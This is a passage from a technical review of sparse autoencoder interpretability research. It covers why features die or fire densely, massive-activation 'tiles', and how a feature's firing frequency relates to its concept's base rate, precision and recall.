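Many of these features recover during training. Those that lost the competition for the top k usually revive within about 200,000 steps, as the winning features shrink. Those with permanently negative pre-activations get no training signal, so they can recover only as the autoencoder's bias vector **b** learns the mean. After 2 million steps at a γ of 20, the bias had covered about 90% of the distance to the mean. At a γ of 30 or more, it had covered only 50% to 70%, and 75% to 90% of the features were still dead.

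Subtracting the mean at the start removes the problem because the shift is **w**ᵢ·(**μ** − **b**), which is zero when **b** = **μ**. Simon and colleagues start the bias at the centre of the activations instead of at zero. This cut the share of dead features at initialization from 83% to near zero on ESM3, a protein model, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold 3. On ESM3, a trained autoencoder with 2,048 features and a centred start captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while one with 8,192 features and no centring captured 73. The extra dead features were silent because of their random starting weights, not because they respond only to rare proteins.

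This account explains differences between kinds of model better than it explains dead features in language models. Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders with no dead features on every language model they tried. Bricken and colleagues had already started their bias at the geometric median of the data, a kind of centre, and still got a cluster of ultra-rare features. Large learning rates and strong sparsity penalties can kill features during training wherever the bias starts. Centring also fails to prevent dead features when the activations vary almost entirely in a few directions. In Evo1, a genomic model, four of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance, and 73% of features were dead at the start even with centring. Rescaling the data so that it varied equally in every direction brought that share to zero.

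### Feature starvation

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that features can stop firing because of how they relate to each other, which they call feature starvation. Take two features whose directions are almost identical, and an input that lies along that direction with strength 1. Activations of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all reconstruct the input about equally well and have the same L1 penalty, so a tiny change in the input can switch which feature is best to use. An encoder that computes a weighted sum followed by ReLU can't reproduce these jumps, and training may push one feature's pre-activation below zero on every token, after which the feature gets no training signal.

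Their remedy adds a small penalty on the squares of the activations. The squares sum to 1 for (1, 0) but only 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so sharing becomes the single best answer and changes smoothly with the input. They also reduce the L1 penalty for features that are consistently active. They compared this method with TopK, without using any technique for reviving dead features:

| Data | L0, roughly | Dead, TopK | Dead, their method | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, their method |
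|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, highly correlated features | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

The strongest evidence for the theory comes from the artificial data, where few features died under any method when the underlying directions were uncorrelated. The results on real models are harder to interpret, because TopK doesn't use the L1 penalty that the theory is mainly about. The Llama results are also mixed, since the new method keeps many more features alive but reconstructs the activations much less accurately.

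Feature starvation during training and a large constant part in the activations before training could both contribute to dead features. Chaudhry and colleagues' encoder formula applies the weights directly to the activation vector, without subtracting a mean. They rescale each vector to length 1, but this doesn't remove a constant direction. Some of the 80% of features that are dead on Llama may therefore have started with a negative shift. Training the same TopK autoencoder on the same activations with the mean subtracted would show how many.

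Chaudhry and colleagues also think limited sampling explains why some of the remaining features don't fire. Their Llama autoencoders had 131,072 features and were trained on about 400 million tokens, which may be too few to activate very specialised features. An autoencoder also can't learn a feature for a concept that is missing from its training data.

### Testing and reviving silent features

Someone with a finished autoencoder can test a rare feature without knowing what made it rare. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, use the dot product of a feature's encoder and decoder vectors, which they call the alignment score. They justify it with a single feature that rebuilds an input perfectly, so that

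$$\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{w}_{enc}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_{dec}$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with **w**_enc and dividing by **w**_enc·**x** gives **w**_enc·**w**_dec = 1. For a working feature, this product should therefore be near 1 however rarely the feature fires. In all the modern designs examined, the values formed two groups, one of well-aligned features and one near zero.

The score is a useful check on a group of rare features but a weak one on any single feature. It had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely a feature matches one in a separately trained autoencoder, but only 0.32 with automated ratings of interpretability. Brzozowski and Chung also fixed every feature's score at 1 throughout training, which reduced dead features from about 20% to near zero in ReLU autoencoders with 4,096 features. However, the score can't be used to distinguish good features from bad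 ones in an autoencoder trained this way.

Older methods restart features after they die. Bricken and colleagues did this four times during training, for features that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They picked inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly, set each dead feature's decoder to the direction of one of them, and gave its encoder small weights in the same direction. The restarted feature then fired weakly on similar inputs, which let it resume learning. It is effectively a new feature, so restarting doesn't show whether the old one was broken or would have fired on some rare input.

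Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss trains the dead features to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a paper on medical search, applied it to autoencoders trained on Gemini text embeddings, which represent each passage as one vector. With 64 of 9,216 features active per embedding, the loss cut the number that never fired from about 2,713 to 38. Allowing 256 active features also helped, leaving about 374 dead without the auxiliary loss. The counts covered the whole training corpus, so the dead features did not help represent any passage in it.

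Auxiliary losses don't always eliminate dead features. *SynthSAEBench* found that BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka autoencoders still had many on its artificial data when L0 was as low as 15. These features did fire occasionally, but far less than once per window used to classify them as dead. The paper suggests that training had settled on a poor solution. Such features would be classed as dead in a short count and rare in a long one, though the problem is the same.

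## What does it mean when a unit fires on a large share of tokens?

A high frequency is unsurprising for a neuron, since a ReLU neuron whose pre-activations centre on zero fires on about half of all tokens. It is more surprising for a sparse autoencoder feature, because training pushes features to be inactive on most tokens. Many autoencoders still end up with dense features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, but how many they have depends on the autoencoder's design.

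Researchers disagree about what dense features are. Some think they are artefacts. A feature that is on much of the time can reduce the reconstruction error without representing anything, and people often find no pattern in the text on which dense features fire. Smith and colleagues' training penalty makes most sense on this view. Others think dense features represent information that is relevant on almost every token. For example, a model has to track its position in a sentence to predict a full stop, so an autoencoder that reconstructs the model's activations well should have position features that fire often.

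In 2024, Gao and colleagues found evidence for both views in the densest features of several autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The two densest were the same every time, which would be odd if they were accidents of training. One was active on about 40% of tokens and grew stronger later in the context, and the other was active on about 35% and was stronger near the start. But the ten densest features often included two with almost exactly opposite directions, and the less frequent of the two always seemed uninterpretable. They conjectured that these opposites were symptoms of failed optimisation, in which one feature cancels out spurious firings of the other.

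### Removing the directions and retraining

If dense features come from the training procedure alone, an autoencoder should produce them on almost any data. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) tests this on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, layer 25. The researchers trained a TopK autoencoder on a billion tokens of web text and picked out its dense features. They then removed the dense features' directions from the data. If the columns of **Q** are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, this replaces each activation vector **x** with

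$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{Q}\mathbf{Q}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

They trained a new autoencoder on the vectors **x**′. As a control, they trained another after removing the directions of an equal number of non-dense features. They did this with both 16,384 and 32,768 features. At both sizes, the autoencoder trained without the dense directions had far fewer dense features than either the original or the control. In the original runs, the number of dense features levelled off within about 100,000 training steps, so longer training doesn't get rid of them.

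This result is good evidence against the simplest version of the artefact view. A TopK autoencoder normally activates k features on every token whatever the data, so if dense features only served to fill those k places, the retrained autoencoder should have had many of them too. Dense features in Gemma 2 2B therefore depend on particular directions in its activations.

The test doesn't show that each dense feature means something. Also, the control removed about as many directions as the main test but probably less of the variation in the activations, because directions in constant use tend to carry more of it. A stricter control would remove the same number of high-variance directions, chosen without using the autoencoder.

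### Two features on one line

Dense features tend to come in opposite pairs, as Gao and colleagues had noticed. To measure this, the researchers behind *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* gave each feature i an antipodality score:

$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\Big(\cos\big(\mathbf{w}_{enc}^{(i)},\mathbf{w}_{enc}^{(j)}\big)\cdot\cos\big(\mathbf{w}_{dec}^{(i)},\mathbf{w}_{dec}^{(j)}\big)\Big)$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If another feature has an encoder cosine of −0.95 and a decoder cosine of −0.98 with feature i, the score is at least 0.93. Two nearly identical features would also score close to 1, but the researchers found that high scores came only from pairs of opposite features. Most features with a frequency above 30% scored over 0.9. The trend was the same for TopK and JumpReLU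 autoencoders, for GPT-2 and Gemma, and at an earlier layer of Gemma.

Pairs like this occur because a feature's activation can't be negative, so one feature can represent only one side of a quantity that varies in both directions. To reconstruct the full range, an autoencoder uses two features, one for each side.

Suppose two features fire on opposite sides of a single quantity, which is normally distributed over tokens and centred on the autoencoder's bias. If both features have a threshold of zero, each fires on 50% of tokens. With thresholds half a standard deviation from the centre, each fires on 31%, and with thresholds one standard deviation away, on 16%. All of these rates count as dense, but none of them measures how often a concept is present. A feature's firing may mean only that the token lies on one side of the centre. Subtracting one feature's activation from the other's gives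 a signed number that is more informative to study.

This account also fits the data better than cancellation does. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that the two features in most pairs never fire together, so neither can cancel the other's activation.

### Six kinds of dense feature

A line through the activations could still be a line that the model doesn't use. The researchers therefore looked for a function for each dense feature in the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, which have 16,384 features per layer. They sorted the features with automated tests:

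| Kind of dense feature | What the researchers measured | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the context | Over 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | Of the steering tests that changed the topic of the model's text, the share that changed it in the expected direction | Over 75% |
| Output entropy | Share of the encoder weight in ten directions that barely affect which token the model predicts | Over 0.2 |
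| Initial letter | Share of the 100 tokens the feature most promotes, or most suppresses, that start with the same character | At least 90% |
| Part of speech | How well a token's being a "meaningful word" predicts that the feature fires (AUC) | Over 0.75 |
| Principal component | Cosine with the direction along which the activations vary most | Over 0.75 |

To study position features, the researchers ran 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens through the model. They measured how far each activation vector extended along the feature's direction, even when the feature didn't fire, because they suspected that the whole line encodes position. Features that track position in a sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while those that track position in the context occurred throughout the model. When the researchers inserted extra line breaks for formatting, a paragraph feature did not respond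 to them, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks. The tests don't distinguish sentence features from paragraph features well, because paragraphs usually end with a full stop.

Part-of-speech features occur mainly in the first few layers. The researchers used about 200,000 tokens of the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English with a grammatical label for every word. Single categories such as verbs were poor predictors of firing. Grouping nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs together as "meaningful words" gave an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense features. For a yes/no predictor like this one, the AUC is the average of the share of the feature's firings that fall on meaningful words and the share of its silent tokens that are other words, so an AUC of 0.8 leaves many exceptions. One feature in layer 2 fires on words that carry a lot of meaning, while its opposite fires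 on proper nouns and on words like "the" and "in".

Initial-letter features promote or suppress next tokens that start with a particular character. The researchers found 114 of them at layer 25, of which 21 are dense, making up 20% of the layer's dense features. The features for R, M, T, D, I, U and C fire on 11% to 16% of tokens, while a narrower one for tokens starting with "br" fires on 0.6%. Letter features are dense only in the final layer, where the model is about to choose a token.

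The output-entropy features are the hardest to recognise from text. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so it is high when the model is unsure. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, had explained how a neuron can change entropy without favouring any token. At the end of the network, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score for each token, but a few directions in the vector barely affect any score. Just before this step, the model rescales the vector according to its size. A neuron that adds length in one of these directions makes the vector larger, so the rescaling shrinks the rest of the vector and therefore all the scores. If there were only two tokens, with scores of 4 and 2, their probabilities would be 88% and 12%. Halving the scores would change the probabilities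 to 73% and 27%, so the model would still favour the same token but be less confident.

Stolfo and colleagues tested six such neurons in GPT-2 small by fixing each at its average value, with and without the rescaling frozen. Freezing the rescaling removed much of the six neurons' effect on the loss but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The team found neurons like these six in five model families.

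In the Gemma autoencoder for layer 25, only 0.4% of features put more than 0.2 of their encoder weight into the ten directions with the least influence on the scores. Three quarters of these features are dense, and they make up 40% of the layer's dense features. The combined activation of one pair closely follows the entropy of the model's output, and removing the pair's direction lowers the entropy, but much less if the rescaling is frozen. Someone who read only the text on which these features fire would probably call them meaningless, because their function shows up in the output. Other features of this kind had almost no effect on entropy, so this grouping describes their direction better than their function.

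The last kind in the table consists of one opposite pair, which reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. It is not obvious what this pair represents. Changing the autoencoder's size or L0 did not remove such features or produce significantly more of them.

The number of dense features is steady from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers, where the letter and entropy features appear. The researchers explained less than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of several sparse features.

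### Features whose meaning changes with the text

Context-binding features matter most for interpreting a frequency, because the count may not measure how often any single concept occurs. They are found mainly in the middle layers and fire on long runs of consecutive tokens. If a feature fired at random on 30% of tokens, its runs would average 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 tokens, so long runs show that it responds to something about the passage.

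A unit that fires on a large share of tokens seems to respond to different things in different passages. In one text, a feature in layer 12 fires on facts about a casino, and its opposite fires where the casino's owners look for a buyer. In another, the first feature fires on healthcare and its opposite on a press conference. When a language model explained the first feature using examples from a single text, its explanations were specific, such as a particular rock band or the effects of trauma on children. Its explanations from examples in different texts were vague, such as references to a named concept.

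The researchers suggest that these directions work like a register that records which of the passage's topics is currently active. They tested this by steering, which means changing the model's activations while it writes:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases of five or more tokens on which each feature of a pair had fired.
2. The model continued the text, and a second language model judged whether the continuation was more like one feature's phrases, more like the other's, or unclear.
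3. They removed both features' directions from the activations, added one feature's direction at twice the strength it had shown in that text, and had the model write again.
4. They took the cases in which the judge's answer changed and counted how often it changed towards the steered feature.

For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes went in the expected direction, and for one in layer 12, 76.5% did, compared with about half if steering had no effect. For the eleven pairs that did best on the steering test, the judge called 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when the example phrases came from the same text. When the researchers repeated the judging with phrases from other texts, that rose to between 53% and 80%.

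The gap is large, but part of it would appear even for directions with no special role, because a continuation of a text about a casino resembles other phrases from that text more than phrases from unrelated ones. The steering results are better evidence, since both candidate topics come from the same text. They would be stronger with a comparison against random directions, which might also switch the model between a passage's topics if the push is strong enough. The features might also represent something general that neither people nor the judge could put into words.

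If the register account is right, how often a context-binding feature fires depends on how often passages switch between two topics and how long they stay on each. A rate of 25% of tokens therefore gives no information about how common casinos or healthcare are. A fixed label for such a feature would be wrong in most texts, even if it fit the text it was based on.

### Very large activations

A different problem comes from massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few entries of the activation vectors on a few tokens, often the first token of a context. Models use them to create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention from many others regardless of their content. These values can be large enough to dominate the variance in the data. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the first principal component accounted for between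 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

An autoencoder has many equally good ways to reconstruct a signal along a single direction. Suppose the signal has strength c along the direction **v**. A feature that points along **v** can reconstruct it with an activation of c. Two features tilted 60° away from **v** on opposite sides can do it equally well if each has an activation of c, because their sideways parts cancel:

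$$c\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{v} + \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\mathbf{u}\big) + c\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{v} - \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\mathbf{u}\big) = c\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here **u** can be any direction perpendicular to **v**, so there are infinitely many solutions. TopK does not favour any of them, because it limits only the number of active features. Delisle and Tan call the tilted features tiles. An L1 penalty favours the single feature, because its total activation is c instead of 2c. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important features that also appeared in another training run rose from 6% to 95%, with hardly any change in L0 or reconstruction. They measured a feature's importance by how much worse the model predicts text without it.

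Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles. On GPT-2, the typical number was 65 when 64 features could be active on each token, 35 when 32 could, and 64 when the autoencoder had twice as many features. The number seems to depend heavily on how many features the autoencoder has to activate on each token. At most 2.6% of tiles had a match in another training run.

Their remedy, which they call bypass, routes the first principal component around the autoencoder. With **μ** as the mean activation and **v**₁ as the unit vector along the component, the autoencoder trains on

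$$(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu) - \mathbf{v}_1\mathbf{v}_1^{\top}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)$$

and the missing part goes back into the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important features that recur rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. The error on everything outside the first component fell in every model, by 34% in Qwen 2.5 7B and by 5% or less in the others. Gemma 2 2B had little to repair, and its share rose only from 87% to 93.5%.

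These results measure importance rather than frequency, but we can use the published counts to estimate roughly how often tiles fire. In Qwen 2.5 7B, about 27 of the 64 features active on an ordinary token are at least slightly aligned with the first component. Only about 106 features in the autoencoder have that alignment, so each fires on about a quarter of tokens on average. Many of the autoencoder's dense features are therefore probably tiles. The same calculation gives about 5.5% for GPT-2 and 4.4% for Pythia 1.4B. Both are under the 10% cut-off but well above the average frequencies of 2.1% and 0.8%.

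### Whether the two results conflict

These papers conflict less than their titles suggest. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* had already found that dense features span much the same space across training runs with different random initializations, although the individual features differ. Tiles are an extreme case, in which one direction stays fixed while the features that reconstruct it change from run to run.

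The retraining test on Gemma can't distinguish meaningful dense features from tiles. If someone repeated it on Qwen, removing the dense features' directions would remove the first component along with the tiles, and most of the dense features would probably disappear, as they did for Gemma, even though each tile is an arbitrary fragment. So a dense feature can be a real consequence of the model's activations and still have no meaning of its own.

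This objection probably doesn't apply to most of the six kinds. Excluding the first position and special tokens, such as the start-of-text token, reduces the first component's share of the variance in Gemma 2 2B from 76.5% to 14.9%, and the Gemma Scope autoencoders leave special tokens out. The researchers also had evidence beyond frequency for the position, letter and entropy features, because they linked each kind to something measurable in the text or the output. Even the principal-component pair may be stable. Delisle and Tan found exactly two features closely aligned with the first component in their Gemma 2 2B autoencoder, and both recurred in every run. These could be the same sort of pair, one for each direction along the component.

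The objection is stronger for the unexplained half. The Gemma researchers acknowledge that, because dense features fire together so often, an autoencoder can reconstruct the activations as well with mixtures of the model's own directions as with the directions themselves. The problem that produces tiles along one direction could therefore also affect a space of several directions, and removing the first component wouldn't fix it.

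For an existing autoencoder, Delisle and Tan suggest a check that takes less compute than retraining. They exclude every feature whose squared cosine with the first component is 0.01 or more, which removes 0.7% to 3.9% of the live features, depending on the model. Of the 50 most important features that remain, 77.5% to 96% have a match in another run. The check also excludes the few features that point almost straight along the component, which are the most reproducible. It is therefore better for finding suspect features than for deciding which ones to discard.

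## Does a unit's frequency match how common its concept is?

A unit's firing frequency would match its concept's frequency if the unit fired on every instance of the concept and on nothing else, but real units miss some instances and fire on some tokens without the concept. So if a feature for Arabic script fires on 0.1% of tokens, the share of tokens in Arabic script may be higher or lower than 0.1%.

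The base rate b of a concept is the share of tokens where the concept is present. A unit's precision for the concept is the share of its firings that fall on those tokens. Its recall, which some papers call sensitivity, is the share of those tokens where the unit fires.

### How frequency limits precision and recall

Consider the share of all tokens on which the unit is active and the concept is present. Starting from the unit's firings and keeping only the correct ones gives f × precision. Starting from the concept and keeping only the tokens that the unit catches gives recall × b. Both calculations count the same tokens, so

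$$f \times \text{precision} = \text{recall} \times b$$

For example, suppose a concept is present on 200 of 100,000 tokens, and a unit fires on 100 tokens, 80 of which show the concept. Precision is 80%, recall is 40%, and both sides of the equation equal 0.08%.

The frequency alone determines neither precision nor recall. Even if f equals b, this shows only that precision and recall are equal. Both could be 95%, or the unit could fire on entirely different tokens and both would be zero. But a known base rate does put an upper limit on each, because neither can exceed 100%:

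$$\text{precision} \le \frac{b}{f}, \qquad \text{recall} \le \frac{f}{b}$$

| Unit's frequency | Concept's base rate | Highest possible precision | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 100% | 1% |

A unit that fires on 1% of tokens can't be specific to a concept found on 0.01% of them, even if all of its strongest examples show the concept. The same reasoning applies to dense features. If a feature fires on 30% of tokens and a concept is present in 90% of those firings, the concept must be present on at least 27% of tokens.

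### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature is a good test because a program can recognise the concept from the characters. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. The feature's frequency is therefore its recall (the fraction of Arabic-script tokens on which it fires) × 0.13%/0.81, which is at most about 0.16%.

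The feature misses some Arabic tokens. Over 40 million tokens, its activations had a correlation of 0.74 with the program's score for Arabic script. For two rare on/off signals, the correlation is close to the square root of precision × recall, which would put recall at about 68% and the feature's frequency at about 0.11%. This estimate is rough because the measured correlation also reflects how strongly the feature fires.

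Precision rises with the strength of the activation, from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. As a simplification, if the feature fired at only these two levels, about 23% of its firings would have to be weak for the overall precision to be 81%. Raising the threshold to 5 would then remove 23% of the firings but only 7% of the correct ones. The feature would look rarer and more purely Arabic without having changed. The choice of threshold for a neuron can have the same two effects. Even the weakest firings are far from random, since their 25% precision is about 190 times the base rate.

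Precision also depends on the dataset. If the feature fired on every Arabic token, its false firings would fall on about 0.03% of all tokens. In a dataset with a tenth as much Arabic script, false firings would be nearly as common, so the feature's frequency would fall only to about 0.044% and its precision would drop to 30%.

Other features fire on many of the Arabic tokens that this feature misses. In a random sample of text, the feature failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and another Arabic-specific feature fired on exactly those five. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into several tokens, as it often does, the main feature typically fires only on the last token and a third feature fires on the first. The autoencoder therefore represents Arabic script more completely than the recall of any one feature suggests.

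All of these figures also depend on how researchers define the concept. Bricken and colleagues tested a DNA feature against a rule that accepted only strings of the letters A, T, C and G. In nearly all the examples where the two disagreed, the feature had correctly fired on DNA that the rule rejected, for instance because the sequence contained spaces. A simple precision score would count those firings as errors. Their rule for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, was too broad. It also accepted hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature, so the base64 feature appeared to miss more than it did.

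### Why a unit can be rarer than its concept

A larger autoencoder tends to divide a concept among several features, which is called feature splitting. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on all base64 text. With 4,096 features it had three, which together seemed to cover the same text. One fires mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on base64 that encodes readable text. Each is specific to base64 but fires less often than base64 appears. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found the same pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Their autoencoder with 1 million features had one "San Francisco" feature, the one with 4 million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven.

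Some splitting of concepts across features is unavoidable at these dictionary sizes. With 1,048,576 features and an L0 of 50, a feature of average frequency (0.0048%) could fire on at most 3.7% of the Arabic tokens in Bricken and colleagues' dataset, so covering all of those tokens would take about 27 such features.

Feature absorption leaves less predictable gaps. It can happen when one concept implies another, as the word "snake" implies a word that starts with S. An autoencoder could represent "snake" with one feature for the word and another for its first letter, or it could save an active feature by building the letter's direction into the "snake" feature. In the second case, the "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on "snake" but still fires on "snow". *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, describes how such a feature might fire on 95% of tokens that begin with S and miss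 an arbitrary 5%.

Absorption may not show in the frequency. If that feature's precision were also 95%, its frequency would equal the base rate exactly. It would still miss the same words every time, so anyone using it to detect words with S would never find "snake".

Nested training can reduce the problem. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared it with ordinary training in a toy model with known concepts. The ordinary autoencoder's general features did not fire whenever their more specific versions fired, while the nested autoencoder's general features stayed active.

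In a TopK autoencoder, competition for the k places also makes features miss their concepts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this rank interference in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. These misses should occur mainly on tokens where many other features respond strongly.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* collected 15 texts on which a feature fires, had a language model write ten similar ones, and measured what fraction of those made the feature fire. The average was 0.92 to 0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about 1 million. At perfect precision, a recall of 0.86 would mean that the concept occurs 16% more often than the feature fires.

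Some individual features miss far more. In one autoencoder with 1 million features, 1,347 of the features tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, but 82 of these fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. A feature with perfect precision and a recall of 0.2 fires a fifth as often as its concept appears. Raters who didn't know where the texts came from found 79% of the missed ones indistinguishable from the feature's real examples. The figure was 83% for texts on which the feature really had fired, so bad imitations don't explain most of the misses.

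Sensitivity had almost no correlation with frequency (−0.06), so how often a feature fires is a poor guide to how much of its concept it misses. The test excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens and features that often stopped firing when their text was shortened, which together removed 79% of the features in the largest autoencoders. It also measured recall on imitations of 15 examples per feature, most of them the feature's strongest, and recall on ordinary text may be lower.

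### Why a unit can be more common than its concept

The simplest reason for a mismatch is that a unit responds to several things. One neuron responds to citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so if it fires on most of each, it must fire more often than Korean text occurs. The neuron whose activations best match the Arabic-script feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic script accounts for only a small fraction of its firings.

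Sometimes a unit is precise but researchers have described its concept too narrowly. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on models that search engines use to represent text. One feature fires on "buy", "bought" and "purchase", so it has low precision for the word "buy" but may have high precision for the idea of buying.

A sparsity penalty can also favour one broad feature over several narrow ones. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, gives a formula for when this happens. Suppose k related concepts are present at once, such as apple, banana and pear. Each adds a shared "fruit" direction and a part of its own with length α. With an L0 penalty of λ per active feature, separate features cost kλ and leave no error. One fruit feature costs λ but loses the individual parts, which adds an error of kα² if they are perpendicular. The fruit feature is therefore cheaper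 when

$$\lambda > \alpha^2\,\frac{k}{k-1}$$

With α = 0.5, the broad feature gives a lower loss only if λ exceeds 0.5 when two of the concepts are present, or 0.28 when ten are. When only one is present, that concept's own feature always gives a lower loss. The broad feature fires on any fruit, so it fires more often than "apple" occurs.

Geometry can also make a perfect match impossible. A ReLU unit fires on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model represents cold, mild and hot weather in that order along a line, and each is equally common. A unit that fires on all the mild tokens must also fire on all the cold ones or all the hot ones, so its precision is at most 50% and its frequency is at least twice the base rate of mild weather. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this and show that combining units can help. In the weather example, a "cold or mild" unit and a "mild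 or hot" unit both fire only on the mild tokens.

A unit can also fire as often as its concept occurs but represent something slightly different. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a toy autoencoder with a single feature, trained on data with two concepts. The general concept is present on 25% of inputs, and a special case of it is present on a fifth of those. The trained feature's direction mixes the general concept's direction with some of the special case's. This doesn't make the feature fire more often, because the special case never occurs without the general concept.

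Neuroscientists have a similar problem with cells that seem to respond to one person or place. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that such cells respond on average to only 1–3% of the pictures shown. One cell in the hippocampus fired 45% of its spikes in response to a picture of Stonehenge. But a cell that responds to one picture in a small set may well respond to many things outside it. If the pictures were a fair sample of 10,000 things a person can recognise, a cell that responded to 1–3% of the pictures would respond to 100 to 300 of those things. This is only an illustration, because the pictures in an experiment aren't a random sample.

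### Which concepts get their own feature

How common a concept is also affects whether it has a feature. Templeton and colleagues tested this with 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They ran a phrase naming each concept through Claude 3 Sonnet and took the five features that fired most strongly on the phrase's last token. A language model described what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions specifically identified that concept.

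A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the training data was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features. This held for all three autoencoders they trained, and the curves for the three nearly coincided once they rescaled the frequencies by the number of live features:

| Features | Dead | Live, roughly | 1 / live features | Chance that a unit this rare is silent for 10 million tokens |
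|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million | Under 0.01% |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 3% |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million | 43% |

The last column matters because Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. If tokens are independent, that sample would miss nearly half of the features at the largest autoencoder's threshold, even if they worked perfectly. Some of the 65% counted as dead may therefore just be rare, but this can't be the main explanation unless a great many features are far rarer than the threshold.

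A simple model in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) may explain why the threshold falls where it does. If a concept is either present or absent, giving it a feature reduces the average loss in proportion to the concept's frequency. An autoencoder with M features should therefore cover the M most common concepts. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common word appears about 1/r times as often as the most common one. If concepts also followed Zipf's law and the most common one were present on nearly every token, the M-th most common would have a frequency of about 1/M. Templeton and colleagues had also speculated about a link with Zipf's law.

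A missing feature doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. Several broad features can also identify one specific thing together, as Templeton and colleagues point out with "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which pick out New York City. Each feature would fire far more often than the city comes up.

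The autoencoders' training text was very similar to Sonnet's, so the results can't show whether the threshold depends on how often a concept appeared in Sonnet's training text or in the autoencoders'.

### Why larger autoencoders may find fewer concepts than expected

Under the simple model, doubling the number of features would double the number of concepts. But the measured frequencies don't fit Zipf's law very well. Michaud and colleagues ranked the features of two Gemma Scope autoencoders by frequency. Under Zipf's law, the 10,000th most frequent feature should fire a hundredth as often as the 100th. It fired about a thirtieth as often in the autoencoder with about 16,000 features, and about a fourteenth as often in the one with about 32,000. Clavié and colleagues also found a roughly Zipf-like curve that was flatter than the one for words, with a group of very common features at the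 top.

Splitting might explain part of the flatness, because it replaces a common feature with several rarer ones. Michaud and colleagues warn that absorption and similar effects may also distort the curve, so it does not directly measure how common the model's concepts are.

Feature frequencies are still close enough to word frequencies to be useful for search. Clavié and colleagues gave the features to BM25, a standard search formula that treats rare words as more informative. A term found in half of all documents gets a weight of about 0, and one found in a thousandth of them gets about 6.9. Without any training for this purpose, the method on average did better than the built-in scoring of two of the three search models and worse than that of the third. This suggests that rare features, like rare words, tend to be more specific, though the test doesn't check whether any feature matches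 its concept.

Concepts that vary continuously could make large autoencoders much less efficient. Suppose a model represents the time of year as a point on a circle. An autoencoder can reconstruct the circle crudely with a few features, or more accurately with many, each firing on a short stretch of the year. As the number of features grows, each fires less often, even though the time of year comes up in the text as often as before.

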